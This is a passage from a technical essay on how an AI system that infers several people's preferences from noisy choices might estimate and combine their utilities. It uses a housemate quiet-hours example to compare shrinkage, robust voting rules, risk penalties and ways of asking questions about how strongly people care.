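- A learned prior started from the same broad population and improved it in rounds. In each round, the method averaged everyone's current estimates, uncertainty included, to form a new population, simulated choices from it, and used them to update the estimates.

With few choices per person, the individual fits predicted poorly and the fixed prior did best. The learned prior did best once it had 9 to 12 choices from each person. Before that, there seems to have been too little information about each person to learn what the population was like. An AI that has asked each housemate only five questions may therefore do better with a sensible prior from elsewhere than with one it learns from their answers.

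Both studies score methods on their predictions, and those scores barely reflect the errors that matter most when utilities are summed. A method can therefore score best in these comparisons and still produce spurious extreme utilities. Suppose a person picks quiet 95 percent of the time and a model predicts 99 percent. The model loses only 0.04 in average log-likelihood, about a tenth of the difference between the common-taste and hierarchical yogurt models. But with β = 1, it overestimates the utility gap by 1.65, which is more than the margin in the house.

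### Which population?

After five answers, 86 percent of Ana's shrunk estimate comes from the population mean, so the choice of population matters more than her answers. The AI used the residents of the house as the population, and most of them want the common room open. If it instead uses early-shift workers, and their average gap is +3 with the same τ², her estimate becomes +2.9 and the house goes quiet at ten. That is right if she works an early shift. But if the AI has put her in the wrong group and her true gap is +1, the +2.9 is a spurious extreme utility that comes mostly from other people's preferences.

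Shrinking toward a single broad population has the opposite bias. In the wine model of Chen and colleagues, a customer's utility for a wine combines personal tastes with the wine's general popularity. For a customer with very few purchases, the penalty pulls the personal part to zero, leaving only popularity, which mostly reflects the majority's tastes. The less a member of a minority has told the AI, the more their inferred preferences resemble the majority's.

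Demographic groups seem a poor remedy. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the differences between raters' lines in PRISM. Only gender had a detectable effect. It affected only the offset and explained 1.8 percent of the variance. This result concerns how people use a rating scale, so it doesn't rule out group differences in what they want. Still, it gives a designer little reason to expect age or region to help interpret a person's answers. A person's work timetable is much more directly relevant to quiet hours, but the AI has to know that it matters and be allowed to ask about it.

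The AI could also infer Ana's group from her answers. Suppose most people are drawn from the ordinary population with a mean of −0.39, while a minority has a mean of +3. If that minority makes up 10 percent of people, five quiet answers out of five raise the probability that Ana belongs to it to 76 percent. Her expected gap is then +2.4, and the AI chooses A. If the minority makes up 1 percent, the probability is 22 percent, her expected gap is +1.0, and the AI chooses B. The choice changes when the minority's share is about 5 percent, or five people in a sample the size of the yogurt study.

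## Aggregation rules that allow for uncertain estimates

Shrinkage corrects the estimates, which the AI then adds up as before. A designer can also change how the AI combines them, so that no single estimate decides the outcome. This can help only if the AI misjudges its own uncertainty, because otherwise adding the corrected estimates is already the best it can do.

### When adding is enough

After seeing someone's answers, a Bayesian AI has a *posterior*, a probability for each possible size of that person's gap. To find the option with the highest expected total, it needs only the mean of each person's posterior, even when the errors are related.

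Suppose the AI knows that the other four housemates are at −0.5 each. Ana's gap is +1, or +3 if she works the early shift, and the two are equally likely. The AI correctly assumes that she has β = 1. If she gives five quiet answers out of five, the probability that she works the early shift rises to 79 percent. Her posterior mean is then +2.6, and the AI chooses A. With four quiet answers out of five, the probability is 34 percent and the mean is +1.7, so the AI chooses B. If only one person in ten works the early shift, even five out of five give a probability of 29 percent and a mean of +1.6, and the AI chooses B.

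The AI has no reason to subtract anything for the spread of Ana's posterior. The posterior's mean is +2.6, which makes quiet better by 0.6 on average, and rejecting quiet because of the variance would lose that 0.6. This holds even when the AI searches through many options. If the posteriors are right, the highest of a thousand posterior means isn't too high on average, because the posteriors already allow for lucky records.

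But a posterior can be wrong, as when the AI misses that Ana is a careful chooser and becomes practically certain of +3. The other rules help protect against such errors, but they give worse results when the posterior is accurate.

One can test these rules on two houses where the AI infers the same gaps, +3 for Ana and −0.5 for each of the four others. In the first house, Ana is careful and her true gap is +1, so B is the right choice by a margin of 1. In the second, she has the early shift and her true gap is +3, so A is the right choice by a margin of 1. The plain sum gives A in both houses. Any other rule that uses only these five estimates must also give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one.

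### Putting everyone on the same range

A simple safeguard is to stretch or shrink each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled utility = (utility − person's lowest) / (person's highest − person's lowest)

Dividing by the standard deviation of the person's utilities works similarly. Either method cancels any error that multiplies all of someone's gaps by the same factor, so a wrong β for Ana doesn't affect the result, but neither does the real intensity of her preferences. With two rules the result is a majority vote, so B wins in both houses. With more rules, Ana's need for sleep can still outweigh her other preferences, but it can't make her count for more than anyone else overall.

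Rescaling also magnifies noise in the estimated utilities of people who hardly care. Suppose Ben is indifferent between ten rules, and the AI's estimates of his utilities have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. His inferred utilities will span about 0.3 by chance. If Ana's span 3, an error in Ben's estimates counts about ten times as much after rescaling as an equal error in hers.

Worse, the method breaks down when people rate different options. Suppose everyone agrees that rule 1 is worth 1, rule 2 is worth 2, and so on up to rule 300, but each person rates only rules 1 and 2 and one other. Rescaling gives that other rule a 1 whether it is rule 3 or rule 300, so 298 rules tie for first place. Allouah and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every rescaling method that uses only a person's own scores, treats all options alike and doesn't jump when a score changes slightly.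 With any such method, the AI can fail to recover preferences that everybody shares, whether it combines the rescaled scores by mean, median or another rule that meets some mild conditions.

The AI can avoid this failure by comparing people on options they have all rated. In the example, it could rescale everyone's scores so that the difference between rules 1 and 2 is the same for all. That works because the raters agree. But if Ana cares more than Ben about that difference, rescaling treats her stronger preference as a habit of using bigger numbers.

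### Limits on one person's influence

A designer can limit the effect of a wrong scale on the result without correcting the scale itself. Allouah and colleagues call a voting rule *L-Lipschitz resilient* if adding or removing one person changes each option's score by at most L. The mean and the median both lack this property, even when many people have rated an option. If half a town has a gap of −1 and the other half +1, one more resident can move the median from 0 to +1.

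Their *quadratically regularised median* does have the property. It is the number z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − gᵢ|

where gᵢ is person i's estimated gap. Each person pulls z toward their own estimate with a force of 1, however far away it is. The first term pulls z back toward zero, more strongly the further z moves.

In the house, with L = 0.1, Ana pulls up with a force of 1 and the other four pull down with a force of 4. The net force of 3 balances the pull toward zero at z = −0.3. This result is the same whether the AI infers +30 or +3,000 for Ana. Without her, the result would be −0.4, so she moves it by exactly L. This limit stops the careful Ana from overturning the decision, but it also means the common room goes under the early-shift Ana's bedroom.

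The loss is larger than it may seem, because Allouah and colleagues also prove that the regularised median always has the same sign as the ordinary median. An AI that applies it to the gap between two options therefore makes the same choice as a majority vote, whatever L is. If the other four had gaps of −0.2, A would lead by 0.2 in the true sum, but the regularised median would pick B even if every estimate were exactly right.

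Unlike a sum, it also depends on each person's zero point. Suppose the AI scores the two rules separately. The other four value A at 10 and B at 10.5, while Ana values A at 3 and B at 0. With L = 0.1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3, so A now wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

A *clipped mean*, which caps estimates at the ends of a fixed range before averaging them, keeps more information about intensity than the median does. With clipping at ±1, the sum for the house is 1 − 2 = −1, so the rule picks B, as it does with any cap below 2. If the others have gaps of −0.2, the clipped sum is +0.2, and the rule correctly picks A where the median fails. But the designer has to know in advance how large a real gap can be.

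The *Lipschitz-robustified mean* sets the range from the data. It centres the range on a regularised median with a limit of L/4 and extends it by L × N/4 on either side, where N is the number of people, so a larger group gets a wider range. Allouah and colleagues prove that the rule is L-Lipschitz resilient and that, if every estimate is within Δ of zero, it equals the plain mean once N is at least 8Δ/L. In the house, with L = 0.1, the range runs from −0.2 to +0.05. The result is −0.15, so B wins again. With gaps of up to 3, the rule is guaranteed to equal the plain mean only with at least 240 people.

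In a large group, this rule protects against one bad estimate, but a handful can still overturn the choice. For example, if 200 people in a town of 1,000 have a gap of +1 and 800 have −0.5, the average is −0.2. With L = 0.1, one inflated estimate can add at most 0.0235 to the average, so nine are enough to overturn the choice. Nine are also enough in a town of a million, although each estimate would have to be about 22,200. Errors of that size are practically impossible under a normal distribution, but not under a heavy-tailed one.

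Allouah and colleagues combine these rules in a voting method called Mehestan. It rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, adjusts everyone's scale and zero by comparing people on options they share, and takes a regularised median for each option. They prove that it is L-Lipschitz resilient and recovers unanimous preferences if enough people rate every option. A sufficient number is

(8 / L) × (largest difference between options / smallest non-zero difference)²

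In one of their examples, with four options worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, that means 1,280 raters per option at L = 0.1. With only two options, Mehestan's first step removes all information about how strongly raters prefer one to the other.

Mehestan needed far fewer people in simulations. Allouah and colleagues gave 150 voters the same true preferences over 300 options, but different scales and zero points. Each voter scored a small random share of the options. Half of the voters never scored the best fifth, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the true preferences well once voters scored enough options. A median of rescaled scores did not, though it did better than Mehestan when scores were very scarce. Setting L = 0.1 instead of leaving influence unlimited reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and improved it a great deal when some voters submitted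 random scores. But the honest voters all wanted the same thing equally strongly, so these simulations couldn't detect the harm to someone like the early-shift Ana.

In a version described in an appendix, uncertainty weakens a person's pull. If the AI's distribution for someone's gap is centred on μ and falls off exponentially on both sides with scale δ, the force is 1 − exp(−|z − μ|/δ) instead of 1. With δ = 3 for Ana and exact estimates for the others, the house's score moves from −0.3 to −0.33. This version uses more information than the five estimates, so it could in principle distinguish a well-supported +3 from a lucky one. But it can't help the early-shift Ana, because her pull can't exceed 1.

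### Penalties for disagreement and doubt

Another approach is to subtract something from options whose scores vary. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply it to language models. The model writes several responses, and the method picks one according to how satisfied different people would be with it. In place of the average rating R, it uses the *entropic value*

V = −(1/κ) × log(average of exp(−κR))

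where κ measures aversion to risk. For κ near zero this is the average, and for very large κ it is the lowest rating. In between, it is roughly the average minus κ/2 times the variance. One variant takes all responses whose value is close to the best and picks the one with the least spread.

Zou and colleagues used human raters to compare this variant with picking the response with the highest average score. The variant raised the mean rating from 7.56 to 8.08, lowered the typical spread between raters from 0.67 to 0.55, and raised the average for the worst tenth of prompts from 6.73 to 7.62. In the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, 80 of 100 comparisons were ties. In the fifth with the most, the variant won 51 comparisons and lost 4, and the mean rating rose by about 1.

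The mean probably rose because avoiding controversial responses also avoided some whose scores were too high. If the scores had measured average satisfaction accurately, no other way of choosing from the same responses could have raised the mean.

Developers rarely have many ratings of each response, so Zou and colleagues also reword a response several times and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, and 0.41 after controlling for average score and length. They describe the measure as a way to find prompts worth checking, not as a calibrated estimate of disagreement.

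The penalty is harder to justify when the AI adds up utilities. Part of the reason for the penalty is statistical, since a few ratings of a controversial response are weak evidence of what everyone thinks. In the house, the AI has an estimate for everybody, so the four-to-one preference for B over A reflects what the people there want, not sampling error.

When the penalty is applied to gaps, it also favours whichever option is the baseline, so the same estimates can lead to opposite decisions. If the common room is currently open, the AI calculates how much each person would gain from A. At κ = 1 the entropic value of these gains is −0.28, so the AI leaves the room open. If the house is currently quiet, the AI calculates how much each person would gain from B. The entropic value of those gains is −1.50, so the AI leaves the house quiet.

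Scoring each rule separately doesn't remove the problem. Zou and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves their penalty unchanged. But the zero point of each person's inferred utilities is arbitrary, and adding a different constant for each person changes how much an option's scores vary.

The entropic value also limits each person's influence in only one direction. If the AI infers −10 for one housemate and 0 for the other four, the average is −2, but the entropic value at κ = 1 is −8.4. An inflated dislike therefore distorts the result more than it would in a plain average.

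A more promising use of the formula is to hedge between models. Zou and colleagues apply it to the scores of three reward models, which gives the most pessimistic model extra weight. An AI could do the same with several models of how Ana chooses. With β = 1 the house's sum is +1, and with β = 3 for Ana it is −1. At κ = 1 these combine to −0.43 for A over B, and also to −0.43 for B over A, so the AI again keeps the existing rule. Keeping it may be a sensible precaution for a few weeks while the AI learns more, but the result doesn't show which rule is better.

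### More weight for people measured better

Statisticians who combine several measurements of one quantity usually weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. An AI could weight each housemate's estimated utilities the same way.

Precision weighting works well against a lucky streak. If Ana has given five quiet answers out of five, her estimate is +2.40 with a V of 2.18, while the others have a V of 0.05. She gets 0.6 percent of the total weight, the weighted average is −0.48, and B wins. But precision weighting makes the mistake worse in the case of the careful Ana with a thousand answers. Her V is only 0.02, so she gets 36 percent of the weight instead of 20, and the weighted average is +0.76, compared with a plain average of +0.2.

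A more serious problem with weighting the housemates' gaps by precision is that each gap is a separate quantity, not a repeated measurement of the same one. The weighting gives more influence to people who have answered more questions, and less to people with strong preferences, whose answers are nearly all the same and so provide less information. Shrinkage also discounts uncertain estimates, but it fills in the missing information with what people typically want, so a person with few answers still counts as one person.

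### Using less of the scale

The *Nash product* multiplies people's gains over a default outcome instead of adding them. Tripling one person's utilities triples every option's product, so a separate β error for each person doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the default is having no rule, and each housemate values their less preferred rule at 1 more than that. With the inferred gap of +3, the product is 4 for quiet and 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, for the open room. The open room (B) therefore wins, and the early-shift Ana loses again.

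But the answer depends heavily on the default. If the open room is only 0.2 better than no rule for Ana, the products are 3.2 and 1.0, and A wins. A small error in the 0.2 can decide the outcome, and her choices between A and B contain no information about that value. If the AI infers that she gains nothing from the open room, the open room's product is zero, which gives her a veto.

Some rules discard the size of preferences. The *sign estimator* of Aouad and colleagues pools everyone's comparisons and chooses the utilities whose ranking agrees with the most comparisons. Unlike the standard pooled estimate, it scores a correct prediction the same however confident the prediction is. They prove that it recovers the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every person above the average by some amount, another is below it by the same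 amount.

The test used 200 simulated people, whose preferences a language model inferred from real survey answers. The angle between the estimated and true average tastes, where zero is perfect, fell from 63 degrees with the standard method to 41 degrees with this one. The share of comparisons that the estimate ranked wrongly fell from about 12 percent to 8 percent. The simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its symmetry assumption. But any two of these people differed, on average, by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to pick a given response.

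Preferences in a house with one early riser are far from symmetric. When the true gap is +3, Ana is 2.8 above the average and everyone else is 0.7 below it. Single answers favour quiet 49.3 percent of the time, so the sign estimator picks B. The estimator also fails on the example that Aouad and colleagues use against the standard method, a strong 30 percent minority, because at least 51 percent of choices still favour the majority's option.

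*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) estimates a separate reward model for each person but uses only the rankings these models produce. Each model is a weighted combination of the same small set of basic reward functions, fitted with β = 1 for everyone. A "jury" of these models ranks a chatbot's candidate responses, and an instant-runoff election picks the winner by repeatedly eliminating the response with the fewest first choices. Freedman prefers this rule because language models often produce near-duplicates, which would split the vote in an ordinary election. A wrong β does no harm here, because stretching someone's scores doesn't change their ranking. In both houses, B wins by four votes to one.

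Using rankings removes errors about how strongly people prefer one option to another, but not errors about which option they prefer. Someone who is almost indifferent still gets a full vote, and the AI may have inferred which way that vote goes from a couple of stray answers.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep several reward functions without attaching them to individuals. They call a weighted set of functions *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of weight that favours one response equals the share of people who prefer it. A set may include outliers, which are functions that disagree with people far more often than the best available function does. Halpern and colleagues prove that outliers can't have much total weight in a well-calibrated set, and that removing them keeps the set approximately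 calibrated.

Such pruning doesn't reliably remove spurious extremes, because it tests how often a function disagrees with people's preferences rather than how large its utilities are. Suppose the house's set has one function per person. The functions that favour B disagree with one housemate in five, and Ana's disagrees with four in five. If an outlier is any function that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one, pruning removes Ana's in both houses because she is in a minority. Her function would be removed even if the AI had inferred a gap of only +0.1, while the function of a housemate who sides with the majority would stay even at an absurd −50.

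Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to use the unpruned set without choosing a single function, in which the AI draws a function at random according to its weight and follows it. The house would then be quiet one night in five. Compared with always choosing the right rule, this loses an average of 0.2 per night when Ana is careful and 0.8 when she has the early shift, so neither house has the full loss of 1.

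### Both houses with noisy answers

So far, the test has given the AI a fixed +3 for Ana. It can also measure how often each rule picks the right option when the AI must estimate all five gaps from five answers each. If everyone is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, as the AI assumes, and the AI uses the harmonic estimates, the only errors come from having few answers.

| Rule | Right if Ana's gap is +1 | Right if Ana's gap is +3 |
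|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 69% | 55% |
| Sum with estimates clipped at ±1 | 72% | 35% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 31% |

With two options, the majority vote's row also covers rescaling to a common range and the regularised median of the gaps. Voting prevents only three mistakes per hundred houses in which Ana is an ordinary housemate, and causes at least twenty per hundred in which she has the early shift. It prevents so few because the other four housemates care only mildly, and for each of them, five answers give the wrong preference 28 percent of the time.

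The comparison reverses when the error is large and systematic. If the AI has a thousand answers from each person but assumes β = 1 for Ana, who is careful, the plain sum is almost always wrong and the other rules are almost always right.

### Should one estimate be able to decide?

A utilitarian will object that a bounded rule can override one person's serious need, which a sum is meant to protect. Harsanyi's theorem makes the objection precise. Suppose the five housemates don't yet know which of them will get the early shift. Each has a one in five chance of a gap of +3 and a four in five chance of −0.5, which averages to +0.2, so all five would choose the quiet rule in advance. A majority vote opens the common room whoever gets the shift. This violates Harsanyi's unanimity condition, because everyone would have rejected that outcome beforehand.

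The reply is that one bad estimate can make an unbounded sum choose the wrong option, and the same argument counts against the sum when applied to errors. Suppose the lottery instead decides which housemate will have a true gap of +1 that the AI misreads as +3. Each person's average true gap is now −0.2, so all five would choose the open room in advance. But under the plain sum, they get quiet hours whoever the lottery picks.

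So the dispute turns largely on how often an estimate of that size is real. Suppose an estimate of g for Ana is correct with probability r, and otherwise her gap is +1. Her expected gap is 1 + r(g − 1), and A is the better choice when this exceeds 2, which means

r > 1 / (g − 1)

An estimate of +3 should decide the outcome only if it is real at least half the time. At +6 one time in five is enough, and at +11 one in ten, because ignoring a real need does more harm the greater the need is. So an extreme estimate isn't suspect merely because it would decide the outcome. A bound on estimates improves decisions only if the probability that an estimate is real falls faster than the required probability as estimates grow, which happens if real gaps have a light tail and errors have a heavy one.

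A designer could set the cap at the largest gap anyone might plausibly have about noise, say 5. The early-shift Ana would then lose nothing, and a runaway estimate of +50 could no longer outweigh a whole street. But the careful Ana's false +3 is also below the cap, so it would still decide the outcome for the house.

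## Asking for more evidence about intensity

An AI that has inferred +3 for Ana can ask her a question before acting on that estimate. It should do so when a plausible error in one person's estimate would change the choice.

### When another question is worth asking

A question's *value of information* is how much better the AI expects its choice to be with the answer than without it. Let S be the true sum for A over B, so that choosing A gains S and choosing B gains 0. Then

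value of a question = E[max(0, E[S | answer])] − max(0, E[S])

where E is the AI's expectation and E[S | answer] is its expectation after a particular answer. The value is never negative, and it is zero unless some possible answer would change the choice.

Suppose again that the AI knows the other four are at −0.5 each. It initially considered gaps of +1 and +3 equally likely for Ana, but all five of her answers have been quiet, so it now gives +3 a probability of 79 percent. If it acts now, it chooses A and has a 21 percent chance of being wrong by 1, so knowing Ana's gap for certain would be worth 0.21. One more answer is worth 0.019, because there is a 9 percent chance that she picks the open room, and the AI would then switch to B. Five more answers are worth 0.07 and ten are worth 0.11. If these figures are per evening and the rule will stand for a year, asking ten more questions is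 worth about as much as 38 quiet evenings would be to Ana if her gap were +1.

Questions to the others are worth far less. Suppose the AI's estimate for Ben is typically off by 0.22, as it would be after about 85 answers. His gap would have to be below −1.1 to change the choice, and certainty about him is worth only 0.0003. Ana's two possible gaps lie on either side of the threshold of +2, while almost everything the AI considers possible for Ben leads to the same rule. (If he too had given only five answers, he would be worth asking as well.)

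The AI shouldn't ask questions only when its estimates are extreme. If Ana had picked quiet four times out of five, the AI would choose B with a 34 percent chance of being wrong, so certainty about her preferences would be worth more than if she had picked quiet every time.

Looking only one question ahead can also make a useful question seem worthless. After seven quiet answers out of seven, no single answer would change the choice, but two open-room answers in a row would. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that searches through possible sequences of questions and answers. The method tries to reduce uncertainty about all of a person's preferences, but an AI choosing a house rule can ignore any uncertainty that wouldn't affect the rule.

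The calculation also depends on the AI's beliefs. After a thousand answers, an AI that assumes β = 1 is almost certain that the gap is +3 and has no reason to ask more. It has to allow for the possibility that Ana is careful. If it thinks a gap of +1 with β = 3 is as likely as a gap of +3 with β = 1, learning which is true is worth 0.5. More answers about quiet and the open room are worth nothing, because Ana would pick quiet 95 percent of the time in either case.

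### What mistakes reveal

Comparisons can reveal the size of a gap if the AI knows β, but the most reliable person isn't always the best one to ask. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer helps in estimating the gap, is β² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the preferred option. For a given gap, it peaks when β times the gap is about 2.4, at which point the person errs about one time in twelve. If the gap is 3, the ideal β is 0.8, and an answer from someone with β = 4, who almost never errs, carries about 500 times less information about the gap's size. The person with β = 4 is still the better one to ask which option is preferred, since a single answer from them practically settles it.

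Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, built a method on this difference. They simulated 21 teachers with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether the food was vegan-friendly. For each of 100 questions, the learner chose the teacher whose answer would minimize its expected error about the three weights. It started with reliable teachers, who showed which features were good or bad, and moved to more error-prone ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

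Over 100 runs, this gave more accurate weights than always asking the most reliable teacher, asking one at random or always asking the one with β = 1. Barnett and colleagues plot the gain as curves but give no summary number. They measure success by the accuracy of the weights. For an AI that will add utilities, this is a better measure than the usual test of whether it picks the right restaurant, but it still doesn't measure the value of a better decision.

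All the teachers share one reward function, so the learner can ask any of them, whereas in the house only Ana can answer questions about her preferences. The learner also knows every teacher's β in advance, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not.

Later work tries to estimate people's reliability along the way. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who sometimes see two responses and click the better one. Some read both, while others click at random. The researchers take the responses from two different language models and assume that user j picks the first model's response with probability

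1/2 + ηⱼ × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and ηⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness from their clicks and refitting the distribution of attentiveness across users. Developers can then discard the clicks of inattentive users.

Clicks alone can't separate η from μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 picks the first model 60 percent of the time, and so does a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone, and they suggest that experts could measure it with a few tens of labelled examples. With 50 examples and a true μ of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.74, so the scale of everyone's attentiveness would still be very uncertain. Assuming a shared μ also makes a user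 who sincerely prefers the weaker model look inattentive.

### Questions that separate the two Anas

We can distinguish a careful Ana from one with the early shift by asking other questions, even if we don't know β. For the table, we assume that an hour of cleaning lowers every housemate's utility by 0.5, and that closing the kitchen at six gives 3 less utility than the open common room.

| Evidence | Careful Ana (gap +1, β = 3) | Ana with the early shift (gap +3, β = 1) |
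|---|---|---|
| Picks quiet over the open room | 95% | 95% |
| Accepts four extra hours of cleaning in return for quiet | 5% | 73% |
| Largest risk of a closed kitchen she would run to get quiet | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Average time to decide between quiet and the open room | 9 times as long | 1 |

**Trade-offs.** Four hours of cleaning have a disutility of 2, so the second question directly tests whether Ana's gap exceeds the threshold. One answer is worth 0.34, compared with 0.5 for certainty. But the result depends on the disutility of an hour. If the early shift leaves Ana so tired that an hour's disutility is 1, she will usually refuse, and the AI will wrongly open the common room.

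Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tried trade-offs against money in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Five people compared over 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses and stated how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a 56 percent lower squared error than a model trained on choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. That comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of number it was tested on.

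In a second, more convincing test, the raters also said which of two language models they preferred overall, when the two differed on only three prompts. Fitting the stated amounts identified the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for fitting the choices. So the amounts contain information about which improvements matter most.

The raters' amounts contain less information about who cares most, because nobody had to pay and because Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. Their aim is to learn a single developer's preference, so the division is reasonable, but it removes any difference in overall intensity between raters.

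**Lotteries.** In a *standard gamble*, Ana chooses between the open room for certain and a gamble that gives her quiet with probability 1 − p and a closed kitchen with probability p. The AI varies p until she is indifferent. By expected utility theory,

gap between quiet and open room = p / (1 − p) × gap between open room and closed kitchen

β affects how much her answers scatter around the point of indifference but not where that point is. The answer is only a ratio, though. A lottery can show that Ana cares a third as much about quiet as about the kitchen, but the housemates have to supply the comparison between her kitchen and Ben's.

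In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in the UK about 12 such gambles each. The outcomes were life situations, ranging from a job they loved and a close family to illness and isolation, and some gambles included death. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the person accepted.

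Cooper and colleagues fixed one utility gap at 1 for everyone and fitted each person's other utilities together with a personal choice sensitivity, which plays the role of β. By the usual standard, the model fit 53 percent of participants well. To compare people, the researchers divided each person's utilities by their standard deviation to give everyone equal "voting" power, so the scale for comparing people is also a convention.

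Lotteries also produce extreme values. Some participants, asked to decide for society, refused even the smallest risk of death, which implies an infinite gap. Choices involving very small probabilities are also hard to interpret because people overweight them. By a typical published estimate, people treat a one-in-a-million chance like one in 500. This should be less of a problem for gambles with moderate risks, like Ana's.

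**Response times.** People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The *drift-diffusion model* describes a choice as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when the total reaches a in favour of one option or the other. The evidence drifts at a speed equal to the utility gap u, and a more cautious person has a higher a. In the version used in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024),

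log-odds of the choice = 2 × a × u

average choice / average decision time = u / a

where quiet counts as +1 and the open room as −1. The first equation is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. Multiplying the two gives 2u², so caution cancels and the AI obtains the size of the gap. A careful Ana with a gap of +1 chooses as consistently as the Ana with the early shift, but she takes nine times as long.

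This solution is incomplete because the model assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If Ana's noise is half the standard amount, the model infers a gap twice as large as her true one. Fast answers can also come from habit. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), a study of 30 people, describes a group with short response times and stable preferences, which may have reflected familiarity or habit. If Ana follows her rule about quiet without thinking, her response times make her preference look even stronger.

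The 2024 study fitted the model to real participants' choices and response times in three datasets, then simulated their answers to new questions. Adding response times made the system consistently less likely to misidentify the best option. The main method estimates u/a, which is enough to rank one person's options, but summing these estimates across people would give extra weight to hasty people. A method that cancels a did well less consistently, though getting the scale right could not improve its results in a test on one person at a time.

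In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) compare how strongly two large groups favour an option, using only one timed answer per person. They first checked the method on questions with known answers, such as which of two lines is longer. In a representative UK survey, it contradicted significant results based on choice frequencies alone for almost 40 percent of the questions. They suspect that people gave socially acceptable answers in several of these cases. The method could help the AI compare early-shift workers with everyone else in a town, if their utilities are in comparable units, but a single house has far too few people for it.

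### What asking costs

Recording response times requires no extra effort from the person, but lotteries are much more demanding. The 12 gambles and accompanying questions took people 23 minutes on average, and 17 percent did not complete all the gambles. Some objected to deciding for others or to questions about death, so questions about house rules should be easier.

In the house, most of the questions would go to Ana. If she has the early shift, she may have the least time to answer them, and tiredness can distort the result. If her β falls from 1 to 0.5 during a long session, the AI will infer a gap of +1.5 instead of +3 from her later answers, and may conclude that she doesn't need quiet after all.

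More answers don't necessarily bring the AI closer to a settled preference, since some people's answers shift when they hear the same question again. Repetition also doesn't remove a stable bias, as Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani point out about socially acceptable answers. Varying the form of the question is more useful, because agreement between differently framed questions is better evidence than repeated answers to the same one. For example, Cooper and colleagues asked half their participants to rate the life situations before the gambles and half afterwards, and found no systematic difference on their main measures.

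Asking about intensity also gives people a chance to exaggerate. If Ana knows that her answer about cleaning will decide the rule, she can say yes without meaning it. She can also inflate her answer to a lottery question, or click quickly if she learns that the AI times her.

A binding offer removes the incentive in the cleaning case. If Ana gets quiet only if she actually takes on the four hours, the careful Ana would gain 1 and lose 2, so she does best to refuse. The Ana with the early shift would gain 3 and lose 2, so she does best to accept. If her four hours spare each of the others one hour, they each gain 0.5, which exactly makes up for losing the late common room.

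But the AI set the requirement at four hours of cleaning because it knew what the others would lose. If it has to ask them, and they receive the cleaning as compensation, each of them gains by exaggerating how much they love the common room. The requirement could then rise above what Ana would accept, even if she had the early shift.
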